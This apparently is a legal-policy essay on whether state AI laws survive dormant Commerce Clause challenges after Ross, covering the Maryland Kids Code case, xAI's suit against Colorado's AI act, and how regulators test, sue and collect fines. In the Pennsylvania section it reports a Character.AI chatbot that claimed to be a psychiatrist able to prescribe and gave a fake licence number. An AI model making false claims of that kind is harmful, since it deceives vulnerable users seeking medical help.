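The justices all agreed that extraterritoriality is not a separate test. They noted that many, perhaps most, state laws affect people elsewhere. They read *Healy* and the earlier cases as concerning states that deliberately favored their own economies. A state still can't tie its prices to those of its neighbors, but a challenger can no longer win just by showing that a law has practical effects outside the state.

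The pork industry shows how large those effects can be. Rose (2024) writes that the national market practically forces most hog farmers to follow California's rule, whether or not they sell there. The law still survived the court challenge. An industry may therefore end up applying one state's strict rule to all its customers without that state having violated the Constitution.

Pike balancing survived too, but the justices disagreed about it. Three thought judges couldn't weigh moral and health benefits against producers' costs. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown the right kind of burden, because they complained only that their preferred way of working would cost more. In their 2023 update, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, Goldsmith and Volokh argue that lower courts should follow the group of four. They add that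 a majority of the justices, including some dissenters, accepted that judges can still weigh benefits against burdens.

On this reading, each of Preska's three grounds in *Pataki* is now weaker than it was:

| Ground in *Pataki* | What it depended on | After *Ross* |
|---|---|---|
| New York was controlling conduct elsewhere | Publishers couldn't keep New Yorkers out | No longer enough by itself |
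| The burden exceeded the benefits | People were removing lawful material nationwide, and few cases needed the law | Still available, but the cost of changing a preferred business method doesn't count |
| States' laws would conflict | Publishers couldn't vary a message by state | Probably only as part of Pike balancing |

Goldsmith and Volokh unsurprisingly found some support for their own theory in the Court's pork decision. They quote the Court's list of the pork producers' options, which were to follow California's rule for all their pigs, keep separate supplies, or leave the California market, and they apply the same options to internet companies. The comparison is good, but there is an important difference. A meatpacker can find out which stores its pork goes to, while a website has to guess where a visitor is. Goldsmith and Volokh therefore repeat their condition that the law excuse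 websites that make reasonable efforts.

*Ross* also left alone the old cases about trucks and trains, which protect the means of transport between states. Preska had put the internet in that category. Goldsmith and Volokh reply that a social media post is not a means of transport, and they distinguish rules about content from rules about the network's equipment or protocols. Pennsylvania's 2002 blocking act, which made internet providers install filters that affected customers in other states, was much closer to a transport rule. A law that controls what one website shows people in one state is less like a transport rule.

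Post points out that the Constitution's Due Process Clause still limits states, because it separately requires a substantial connection between a state and the company it regulates. Some lawyers also doubt that the extraterritoriality doctrine has gone. Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, writes of its "persistence" after *Ross*. Companies still make the argument, though they now have to present a law's effects on other states as discrimination or an excessive burden.

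### Age checks in Texas and privacy in Maryland

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks against a First Amendment challenge. It didn't decide whether Texas had burdened interstate commerce, so the ruling isn't a general approval of sorting users by state. A law that survives a free speech challenge can still be struck down for burdening interstate commerce. A law can also restrict too much speech even if geolocation makes it easy to follow.

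In *NetChoice v. Brown*, before the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, NetChoice is challenging Maryland's Age-Appropriate Design Code, known as the Kids Code. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The law, which took effect in October 2024, restricts how companies use children's data and how they design products that children are likely to use, and requires them to consider children's best interests. The court quotes *Paxton* for the narrower point that the First Amendment "leaves undisturbed States' traditional power to prevent minors from accessing" some harmful speech. Judge Richard Bennett added that states still can't burden access to speech too heavily while protecting children.

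NetChoice sued in February 2025, at first on free speech, vagueness and federal preemption grounds. After a hearing that November, Bennett refused to dismiss the case. He found the claims plausible without deciding whether they were right, and the law stayed in force. In July 2026 he let NetChoice add a dormant Commerce Clause claim. According to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026), NetChoice argues that the law could force websites to collect data on where people live or to apply Maryland's rules outside the state.

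Mealey's *Judge Allows Amended Complaint Filing In NetChoice Challenge To Maryland Minors' Law* (2026) reports that Judge Bennett let NetChoice amend its complaint because it had been diligent. He called the new claim not clearly frivolous, which is a very low standard, and did not decide whether the law burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

The claim about residence has some merit. The Kids Code defines a consumer as an individual resident of Maryland, so even a perfect lookup of a child's current location wouldn't show whether the law covers her. A company could ask all its users where they live, but it would then be collecting more personal information to follow a privacy law.

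Some companies might need to know where their users live just to find out whether the law covers them. The Kids Code applies to businesses with annual revenue above $25 million, and to smaller ones that handle the data of at least 50,000 "consumers, households, or devices" a year or earn at least half their revenue from selling consumers' data. If "consumers" means Maryland residents here too, a smaller company can't apply the test without estimating how many of its users live in Maryland. The thresholds do exempt many of the tiny websites Post worries about.

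A company could avoid asking users where they live by giving every American child Maryland's protections. NetChoice objects to that as well, but hog farmers made much the same complaint about California in *Ross* and lost, so NetChoice would have to show more than an effect on other states. Its better argument is probably that collecting this information from everyone would be costly and intrusive, with very little benefit to Maryland's children.

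Maryland can answer that its law doesn't require perfect compliance. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, but a company in substantial compliance gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. This is close to the allowance for reasonable efforts that Goldsmith and Volokh want. If Maryland's courts accepted a billing address or a good location estimate as reasonable evidence of residence, much of the burden would disappear.

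Maryland is in the Fourth Circuit, which may help NetChoice. That court followed *Pataki* in 2004. Several other appeals courts had limited the extraterritoriality cases to laws about prices, but the Fourth Circuit refused to do so in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Frosh* (2018). Bennett would have to decide how much of those rulings still applies after *Ross*. He would also need evidence about how much companies already know about where their users live and what it would cost them to learn the rest.

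## Do state AI laws reach too far?

The cases about websites and pork suggest that a state's law is more likely to survive a challenge when a company can follow it in that state alone. For an AI company, that depends largely on whether the law regulates a model's outputs or its training. A provider can usually follow a rule about outputs in just one state by adding a filter or an instruction for users there. It generally can't do the same with a rule about training, because it trains a model once and then serves everyone from the same parameters.

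### Outputs and training

New York already limits what chatbots may say to minors. Suppose it also forbade companies to train models on teenagers' social media posts. A provider can stop its chatbot from flattering a 15-year-old in Buffalo without changing anything for a 15-year-old in Ohio, but it can't take the posts out of the model each time someone in Buffalo sends a message. It would have to train a second model without the posts, leave New York, or follow New York's rule in the one model it offers everywhere.

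Some state laws regulate safety planning and model releases rather than outputs or training. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) discuss the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed that year. It requires certain developers to write safety plans and could stop them from releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

| What the law regulates | Example | How a provider could comply in that state alone |
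|---|---|---|
| What a service outputs to people in the state | New York's 2026 law for minors | Instructions and filters for users who appear to be there |
| Decisions about the state's residents, wherever a company makes them | Colorado's 2024 AI act | Different handling for residents, if the company knows who they are |
| Documents about a model | The RAISE Act's safety plans | No need to, since one document can serve every state |
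| How a company trains a model, or whether it may release it | The RAISE Act's limit on releasing dangerous models | A second model, or withdrawal |

One company may easily limit a law's effects to a single state while another can't. xAI could comply with Minnesota's nudification ban by changing Grok only in that state. But the ban also covers downloads, and the developer of an open-weight image model can't control where its copies go. A court could reasonably uphold the ban against xAI and still find that it burdens the open-weight developer too heavily.

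A state can also turn a rule about production into a condition of sale, as California did with pork. The Supreme Court upheld that law even though producers alleged that compliance would raise the cost of a pig by 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million across the industry. An AI company therefore probably couldn't defeat a similar law just by showing that a second model would be expensive, as long as it could leave the state instead. The state's position would be much weaker if it tried to regulate training directly, whether or not the model was sold or used there.

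### The case against state laws

The law firm Arnold & Porter drew much the same line in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for the American Innovators Network. The firm concludes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. It also accepts that a company is unlikely to win under Pike balancing if it can geofence its product. These concessions are significant because the client is an industry group with an interest in limiting state regulation.

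The firm sees more risk for a state that regulates work done elsewhere. For example, a North Dakota law on developing AI applications, justified by the state's interest in "safe" AI, would be vulnerable, especially if the development had little effect in North Dakota. The firm compares it to a California law that required a royalty when someone resold a Californian's artwork, even in another state. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit struck down that requirement for out-of-state sales.

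In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down Minnesota's limits on what drug makers could charge wholesalers, because the sales took place outside Minnesota. Critics of state AI laws cite the case as evidence that the extraterritoriality doctrine still applies after the pork ruling. But the case concerned prices, where the older precedents are strongest, so it doesn't show how a court would treat a law about AI models.

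To challenge a law under Pike balancing, Arnold & Porter would look for one that a company can't avoid by leaving the state or making a separate version of its product. The firm's example is a law that applies whenever people "use" a tool in the state, even if the developer never offered it there and consumers brought it in themselves. A company would also have a better case if it couldn't pass the cost of complying on to customers, or if people in other states bore most of that cost.

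Perault and Ramaswamy argue that small AI developers often face these problems. They work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so it would benefit if courts struck down costly state laws. Their argument is most persuasive for open-source models. A developer in Washington State can't stop people from taking its model to New York, so a New York rule against releasing it could keep the model from people in every state. The developer can't realistically withdraw from New York the way a pork producer can stop selling to California.

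Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that companies can't raise prices to cover the cost of compliance when their chatbots are free, so a law in one state might end free access everywhere. This argument is less convincing, since these companies can also sell subscriptions or advertising. They acknowledge that a judge might treat free access as merely a preferred way of doing business, which the pork ruling doesn't protect.

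Much of their paper is about audits, disclosures and safety plans. They are right that a developer can't write a meaningful safety plan for New York alone, but one plan can serve every state. Writing it may be expensive, particularly for a company without a lawyer, but it doesn't change the product for people in Ohio. The RAISE Act also applies only above a threshold based on training cost, which should exempt some of the startups they worry about.

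Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to regulate the national market for models and states to regulate harmful uses within their borders. They see no Commerce Clause problem, for example, with a New York proposal to impose liability when chatbots impersonate licensed professionals. By the same reasoning, a state could regulate most of what a hosted chatbot outputs to people in that state.

### The case for state laws

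*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, makes the opposing case. *Pataki* rested on the finding that publishers couldn't tell which readers were in New York. The essay argues that this finding is out of date because online services now have "geolocation, identity verification, feature toggling, and jurisdiction-specific access controls". If a company can use these tools to obey a state's law only in that state, the law should have little effect elsewhere.

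On this view, which is a fair reading of the pork ruling, a patchwork of laws is a normal result of having fifty states. Someone who challenges a law has to prove that the burdens of that particular law are too great for the good it does. General warnings about innovation or competition with China aren't enough.

The essay relies too heavily on *Paxton*, though. It quotes the Supreme Court on how much the internet has changed since its "then-nascent" days, but the list of tools comes from the essay, not the Court, and the case was about free speech. The essay also doesn't examine how accurate the tools are. A location lookup that puts one American in five in the wrong state may be accurate enough for a rule that excuses honest mistakes, but may make a strict rule very expensive.

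It also defends state AI laws too broadly by claiming that they don't regulate conduct wholly outside the state or require nationwide design choices. The claim is true of a law on what a chatbot outputs to children in New York, doubtful for a law that applies to a state's residents wherever they travel, and probably wrong for a law that prevents a developer from releasing an open-weight model.

Each side is therefore right about different laws. The defense of state laws assumes that companies can cheaply tailor their products to each state, which is mostly true of the outputs of hosted models. Critics are mostly right that companies can't do this at all for training or for models that users download. The challenger normally has to prove the burden, so a state has the advantage when nobody has measured the cost of tailoring.

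### xAI's complaint about Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court in Denver to strike down Colorado's AI act, SB 24-205, before it took effect. The act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or results based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. They also had to publish information about how they managed the risk of such discrimination. Each violation carried a $20,000 penalty.

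xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made six claims against the act. Two relied on the First Amendment, two concerned interstate commerce, and one called the act unconstitutionally vague. The remaining claim alleged that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by exempting systems used only to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

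The first of these was extraterritoriality. The act protected any "Colorado resident", wherever that person was. xAI gave the example of a health care company that has no offices in Colorado and uses Grok in a medical decision about a Coloradan visiting one of its clinics outside the state. On xAI's reading, Colorado could impose a penalty over that decision, although the patient, the clinic and both companies were outside Colorado.

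xAI had a useful precedent. In 2022 the Eighth Circuit rejected a Minnesota law on precious-metal dealers because it covered their deals with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. That ruling came before the pork case, and courts in Colorado don't have to follow it, but it involved the same mistake of tying a law to residence alone.

Other parts of the claim were weaker. xAI quoted a footnote in the pork ruling about laws that regulate out-of-state deals by people "with no connection to the State", but xAI had business customers and many registered users in Colorado. It also complained that the act applied even when the effect on a Coloradan was unforeseeable, but the duty of care covered only "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks.

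In its Pike balancing argument, xAI alleged that it would have to "alter its products nationwide" to satisfy Colorado. It alleged that retraining the model would take a significant investment, but it didn't explain why it couldn't offer a Colorado version of Grok or estimate what one would cost.

The complaint is also inconsistent about whether retraining was necessary. xAI asserts that every way of complying would mean changing the training data, the model's internal design or its fine-tuning, but cites research in the same paragraph on reducing bias by changing the system prompt. Elsewhere, xAI explains that developers can restrict a model with system prompts and with filters that check its answers. A provider can use different prompts and filters in different states.

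xAI could have made a better argument from the way companies use these systems. Suppose an employer in Texas asks Grok to rank 200 applicants for one job, and six of them live in Colorado. The employer has their addresses, so it could tell xAI which six they are. But it can't sensibly rank those six with one version of Grok and the other 194 with another, because it has to compare them all. It would probably use the Colorado version for everyone.

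A filter would also have trouble, because unequal results for women or older applicants often show up only across many decisions, and a filter that checks one answer at a time may find nothing wrong. xAI made a Minnesota version of Grok, so it can tailor a feature to one state, but that doesn't show it could have tailored a hiring tool to Colorado's act.

### How the lawsuit was put on hold

The US Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24. Colorado didn't object, and the judge agreed the same day. The department's press release describes only the equal protection claim. The department argued that the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in results, which pushed them to take race and sex into account. It didn't need to address interstate commerce, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that it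 certifies as important to the public.

Colorado then agreed not to enforce the act for the time being. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the arrangement on April 27, in an order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The order works as follows:

- Once the attorney general, Philip Weiser, adopts final rules under the act or its replacement, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction and, if necessary, to amend its complaint.
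- Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.
- The protection extends to any law that replaced or amended the act during the 2026 legislative session.

If Weiser adopted final rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to file its request. If the court then ruled on March 1, Colorado could never penalize violations that occurred before March 16. The wording isn't limited to xAI, so other companies appear to get the same protection. Chung approved the pause because both sides wanted it and it would save them the cost of litigating. He didn't rule on whether the act was constitutional.

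Legislators introduced a replacement bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It instead requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

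The lawsuit probably didn't cause this change by itself. Polis had signed the 2024 act "with reservations", and Weiser had called it "really problematic". The legislature had already delayed the act from February to June 2026. By xAI's own account, a working group that Polis set up proposed on March 17 to remove the duty, more than three weeks before xAI sued. The suit and the Justice Department's support for it may have made legislators act faster.

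*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) noted on November 20 that the 2024 act never took effect and that the new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Weiser published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked him to give companies at least another twelve months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). His office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

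By mid-November the court's docket listed neither a request for an injunction nor an amended complaint. If xAI continues its suit, it will have to challenge a law that no longer contains the duty it mainly objected to. It could still challenge the remaining disclosures as compelled speech, but it would find it much harder to claim that Colorado was forcing it to redesign Grok for the whole country.

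The draft rules also cover Colorado's separate chatbot law, HB 26-1263. The April order covers only the 2024 act and any law that replaces or amends it, so the order probably doesn't protect chatbot companies. Colorado may therefore be able to enforce its chatbot rules before its rules for hiring and lending software.

### The executive order and the task force

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case as part of a wider federal campaign. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump criticized state AI laws for creating "50 different regulatory regimes" and sometimes regulating beyond state borders. He cited the Colorado act as an example. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

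The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Federal agencies were to consider withholding grants from states with such laws. Weiser responded that he would go to court if the administration withheld money from Colorado over its act.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that a president can't override state law by announcing a policy, or set new conditions on federal grants without Congress. This objection is stronger against the threat to withhold money than against the task force, because the task force's lawsuits have no effect on a state law unless a judge agrees with them.

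Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the Colorado filing as the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's free speech challenge in Minnesota. Neither court has ruled on the executive order's claim that state AI laws burden interstate commerce.

The administration has also argued that states shouldn't make AI models less truthful. It warned in the order that Colorado's act might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes. When the Justice Department joined the case, David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, posted that models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Neither the order nor the post overrides a state law.

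Even a valid federal rule protecting truthful outputs would not affect many state rules on AI behavior. Minnesota bans realistic fake pictures, which are not truthful. New York requires chatbots to tell users that they aren't human, and its law for minors forbids chatbots to suggest that they have human emotions, which arguably makes their answers more truthful. The federal rule would matter more where a state requires a chatbot to withhold accurate information. For example, a chatbot that follows California's rules on preventing suicide content might refuse to tell a user which drugs are dangerous in an overdose.

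### What Congress could do

Congress could settle much of this by statute, and several proposals would override state AI laws at least temporarily. The bipartisan House proposal from June would do so for three years. Republicans had earlier sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Polis supported, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In April, xAI cited another House bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, as one of several national framework proposals that hadn't passed. A moratorium without exceptions would suspend Minnesota's image ban, New York's chatbot rules, and any state rules on training, even though providers can follow the first two locally. A narrower law could override state rules on training but let states regulate outputs, roughly as Perault and Ramaswamy propose.

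Congress could instead pass a statute expressly allowing states to regulate what chatbots output to people within their borders. The dormant Commerce Clause limits states only where Congress hasn't authorized their laws, so companies could no longer challenge these state laws for burdening interstate commerce. They could still bring free speech claims like xAI's in Minnesota.

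## Can a state detect and punish a breach?

A state whose AI law survives in court still has to enforce it. Officials must find out that a chatbot or image tool broke the law, prove that the breach happened in the state, bring the company before a court, and collect any penalty.

### Noticing a breach

Anyone can open a web page to check whether it breaks the law, but normally only one user sees a chatbot's answer. Regulators therefore often learn of problems late. In January 2026, after wide press coverage, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case about the sexualized pictures people were making with Grok. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told members of Parliament in October that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok had done, according to the transcript in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

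When a rule forbids something that users enjoy, the state has to look for breaches itself rather than wait for complaints. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online has good reason to complain, but a 15-year-old in Buffalo is unlikely to write to New York's attorney general because a chatbot flattered her, and her parents may never see the conversation.

### Testing from inside the state

Pennsylvania investigated Character.AI, a service where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. A state investigator opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, Fortune (2026) reported. One, "Emilie", was described as a "doctor of psychiatry". The investigator told it that he felt sad, empty and unmotivated. The chatbot offered to schedule a mental health assessment, claimed it could prescribe medication and gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number, according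 to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026).

The license number also helps with the second step, proving that the breach happened in the state. A company can hardly argue that a conversation between a Pennsylvania official and a chatbot claiming a Pennsylvania license happened somewhere else.

An investigator has to be more careful when a provider follows a rule in only one state. Suppose that in 2027 New York wants to check whether a chatbot flatters minors. The investigator could open an account as a 15-year-old, connect through home broadband in Buffalo, and record the screen, the time and the phone's GPS position. If she worked from an office whose traffic joined the internet in New Jersey, she might get the New Jersey version of the chatbot. She would then have found a location error, but would not have tested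 the New York filter. She should also use the app that teenagers use, because a provider may apply different filters to requests through its API.

### How many tests are enough

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the provider is obeying the law. Suppose the chatbot gives a banned answer to a share p of suitable prompts, meaning prompts that might plausibly lead to one. The chance of seeing at least one banned answer in n independent tests is

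1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the investigator needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small.

| How often the banned answer occurs | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% of suitable prompts | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a model gives a banned answer to 0.1% of suitable prompts, an investigator who tests 100 of them would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Yet if teenagers in New York sent 500,000 such prompts a day, they would get about 500 banned answers.

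The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble what users type. Sending one prompt 3,000 times mostly tests that prompt. A script can easily send 3,000 varied prompts, but someone then has to read the answers, which takes 50 hours at one minute per answer, or trust another model to grade them.

One recorded banned answer is much stronger evidence than one clean result, and under a law that punishes every violation, it may be all the state needs. But it doesn't show how common such answers are. If 3 of 3,000 tests produced a banned answer, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. Under a law that requires only reasonable efforts, the company's lawyers would call the three answers flukes, and the state would need more evidence to prove carelessness.

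Providers can also change a hosted model overnight without telling anyone. A test in March doesn't show what the service did in June, and if the provider updates a filter halfway through 3,000 tests, the results mix two systems. A company can also fix a problem quickly once a regulator notices it. Ofcom found that X accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom then dropped that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. The fix gave children in the UK better protection, but X received no penalty for the earlier failure.

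Regulators can avoid many of these problems by demanding the company's own records. Logs record what real users received, and a history of filter changes shows when the service behaved differently. Under British law, companies risk a fine if they don't answer Ofcom's requests accurately, completely and on time. But logs may contain private conversations, and a provider may have deleted its logs.

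### The cases so far

States have brought several cases against chatbot companies, but the best-documented ones rely on older, general laws. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, in May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act, which governs who may practice medicine. Kentucky had sued the company in January. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to copy the Florida case.

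On October 14, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they accuse the company of unfair and deceptive trade practices for marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

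A deception case avoids much of the statistical problem, because the state can compare a company's advertising with its internal documents and doesn't have to show how often the chatbot misbehaves. But it enforces a behavioral rule only indirectly. Unless the court orders safeguards, a company could respond by making more modest claims without changing the product.

Attorneys general can win large sums from companies that have the money. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits against OpenAI followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media. Character Technologies, by contrast, filed for bankruptcy in October. Bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from seeking an order against unlawful conduct, but a state that wins a penalty has to wait for payment along with the other creditors.

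Under pressure from parents and lawmakers, Character.AI had already stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the restrictions on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Public pressure worked faster than the courts here, but only a court order or a statute would bind the next owner.

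Foreign regulators have also acted, with mixed results. By January 2026 Ofcom had fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks, not for the pictures it made, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. Its case on illegal content on X was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, blocking Grok altogether by January, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

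### When a court has power over a distant company

A state's courts can hear nearly any case against a company based there. To sue a company based elsewhere, the state or an injured person has to show that the company has enough ties to the state for its courts to have power over the company, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. This is hard to show for websites because they work the same way in every state. For years, courts in the western United States required proof that an online business had singled out the state, a rule known as "differential targeting".

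The Ninth Circuit dropped that requirement on April 21, 2025, in *Briskin v. Shopify*. Shopify is a Canadian company that processes payments for online stores. Briskin, a Californian, alleged that it had put tracking software on his device while he was shopping and had then used and sold his data. A trial judge and three appeals judges thought that California's courts had no power over Shopify, but a larger panel of the same appeals court disagreed. Bloomberg Law lists the three questions it considered:

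1. Did Shopify expressly aim its conduct at California?
2. Did Briskin's claims arise out of that conduct?
3. Was it fair to make Shopify defend itself there?

The judges answered yes to all three. Shopify argued that it treated Californians like everyone else. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*, the court replied that a company doesn't escape a state's courts just because it does the same thing everywhere, and it overruled earlier decisions that had required a company to treat the state differently from others. The lawyer Stigi emphasizes that Shopify knew the consumers whose data it took were in California.

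An AI provider that looks up users' locations to obey California's chatbot law also creates evidence that it knowingly served Californians. It stores their conversations and charges some of them for subscriptions, which arguably connects it to the state more closely than Shopify's tracking did. A provider that blocks California has a better argument that it never targeted the state.

*Briskin* was a privacy case, and other courts may not follow it. *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025), a legal alert, calls it an "outlier opinion". The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, but not state courts or federal courts elsewhere. Whether other courts follow it hardly matters for OpenAI, which has paying customers all over the country. It matters more for the operator of a small foreign chatbot with a few hundred free users in a state, and for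 the developer of a downloadable model that somebody else brought into the state.

### Collecting from a company abroad

A court has little power over a company that has no assets it can seize. 4chan, an American message board, has tested this in Britain, and a foreign chatbot company with no British office would be in the same position. Ofcom holds that a company serving people in the UK must obey UK law, wherever it is based. The Online Safety Act "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see", according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026).

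Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records how the dispute grew:

- **April 2025:** Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content. 4chan didn't reply.
- **October 2025:** Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.
- **March 2026:** Ofcom fined it £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for gaps in its terms of service. Daily penalties of £800 in total could run from April 3 to June 1.

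4chan owes about £594,000 if every daily penalty ran for its full term, and it hasn't paid. According to an article on Mondaq, it argued, among other things, that Ofcom's orders had no legal effect in the United States because the regulator sent them by email instead of using the treaty between the US and the UK.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, also sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on September 15, 2026, because foreign government agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. In *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, Curcio (2026) quotes him as saying that the forums wanted to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

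US law may work better as a defence when Ofcom tries to collect its fines. Contreras didn't decide whether Ofcom could collect them in the United States, but he noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and may not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes both remarks. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and his title is an overstatement. But he also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told Parliament that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to "accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

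Ofcom's overall record is similar. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee that only two providers had paid, and that their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. He explained that most of the early cases concerned small services overseas. When a company has assets in the UK, as the largest technology companies usually do, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs.

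Unpaid fines can still change what a service does. A political blog quoted in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, reports that four of the sites Ofcom fined have blocked British users, while three carry on as before. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. He doesn't show how many of the others fully complied, but his count suggests that open defiance is rare.

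In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to drop a foreign service, or internet providers to block it. At present it can do this only while a breach continues, so a site that owes a fine but has blocked British users is safe from such an order. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this. An American state would find it harder to copy the blocking power. Pennsylvania's 2002 blocking law cut off more than a million innocent websites.

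States can more easily collect from companies in other states. The US Constitution generally requires each state to honor the others' court judgments, although a company could try to invoke an old exception for penalties that resemble criminal punishment.

### Users who hide where they are

Even a company that wants to obey may miss users with VPNs, and legislatures have to decide who bears that risk. Some laws put it on the company. New York's 2026 law treats conduct as outside the state only if the user is "physically located outside of the state", so the user's actual location matters. Minnesota's nudification ban imposes strict liability. The UK's Online Safety Act instead requires "proportionate systems and processes" to keep people from illegal content, and Maine asks betting companies only to "reasonably detect" where a bettor is.

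In practice, Ofcom accepts ordinary geoblocking. In July 2026 it said it could take no further legal action against a pro-suicide forum that had blocked most UK users, even though people could still reach the forum through a VPN (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*).

Suppose a man in Duluth uses a VPN to appear to be in Oslo and makes a fake nude of a coworker. Under strict liability, the AI company could owe Minnesota a penalty even though it had no good way to tell that he was there. If the law required only reasonable efforts, the company would probably owe nothing as long as it had looked up the location of his IP address and checked his billing details.

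The best argument for strict liability is that the coworker is harmed just as much either way and had no part in the deception, while the company earned money from the tool. The argument is weaker when a rule protects the user. An adult in New York who turns on a VPN to avoid the restricted version of a chatbot has made his own choice, though a 13-year-old who does the same still needs protecting.

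A requirement to make reasonable efforts is harder for a state to enforce than a ban on certain outputs. An investigator can catch a banned output with one recorded conversation, but to prove carelessness, the state needs to know what checks the company ran and what better ones would have cost. A company may also pick the cheapest check available, as Kalshi did when it relied on the addresses its customers had typed in.

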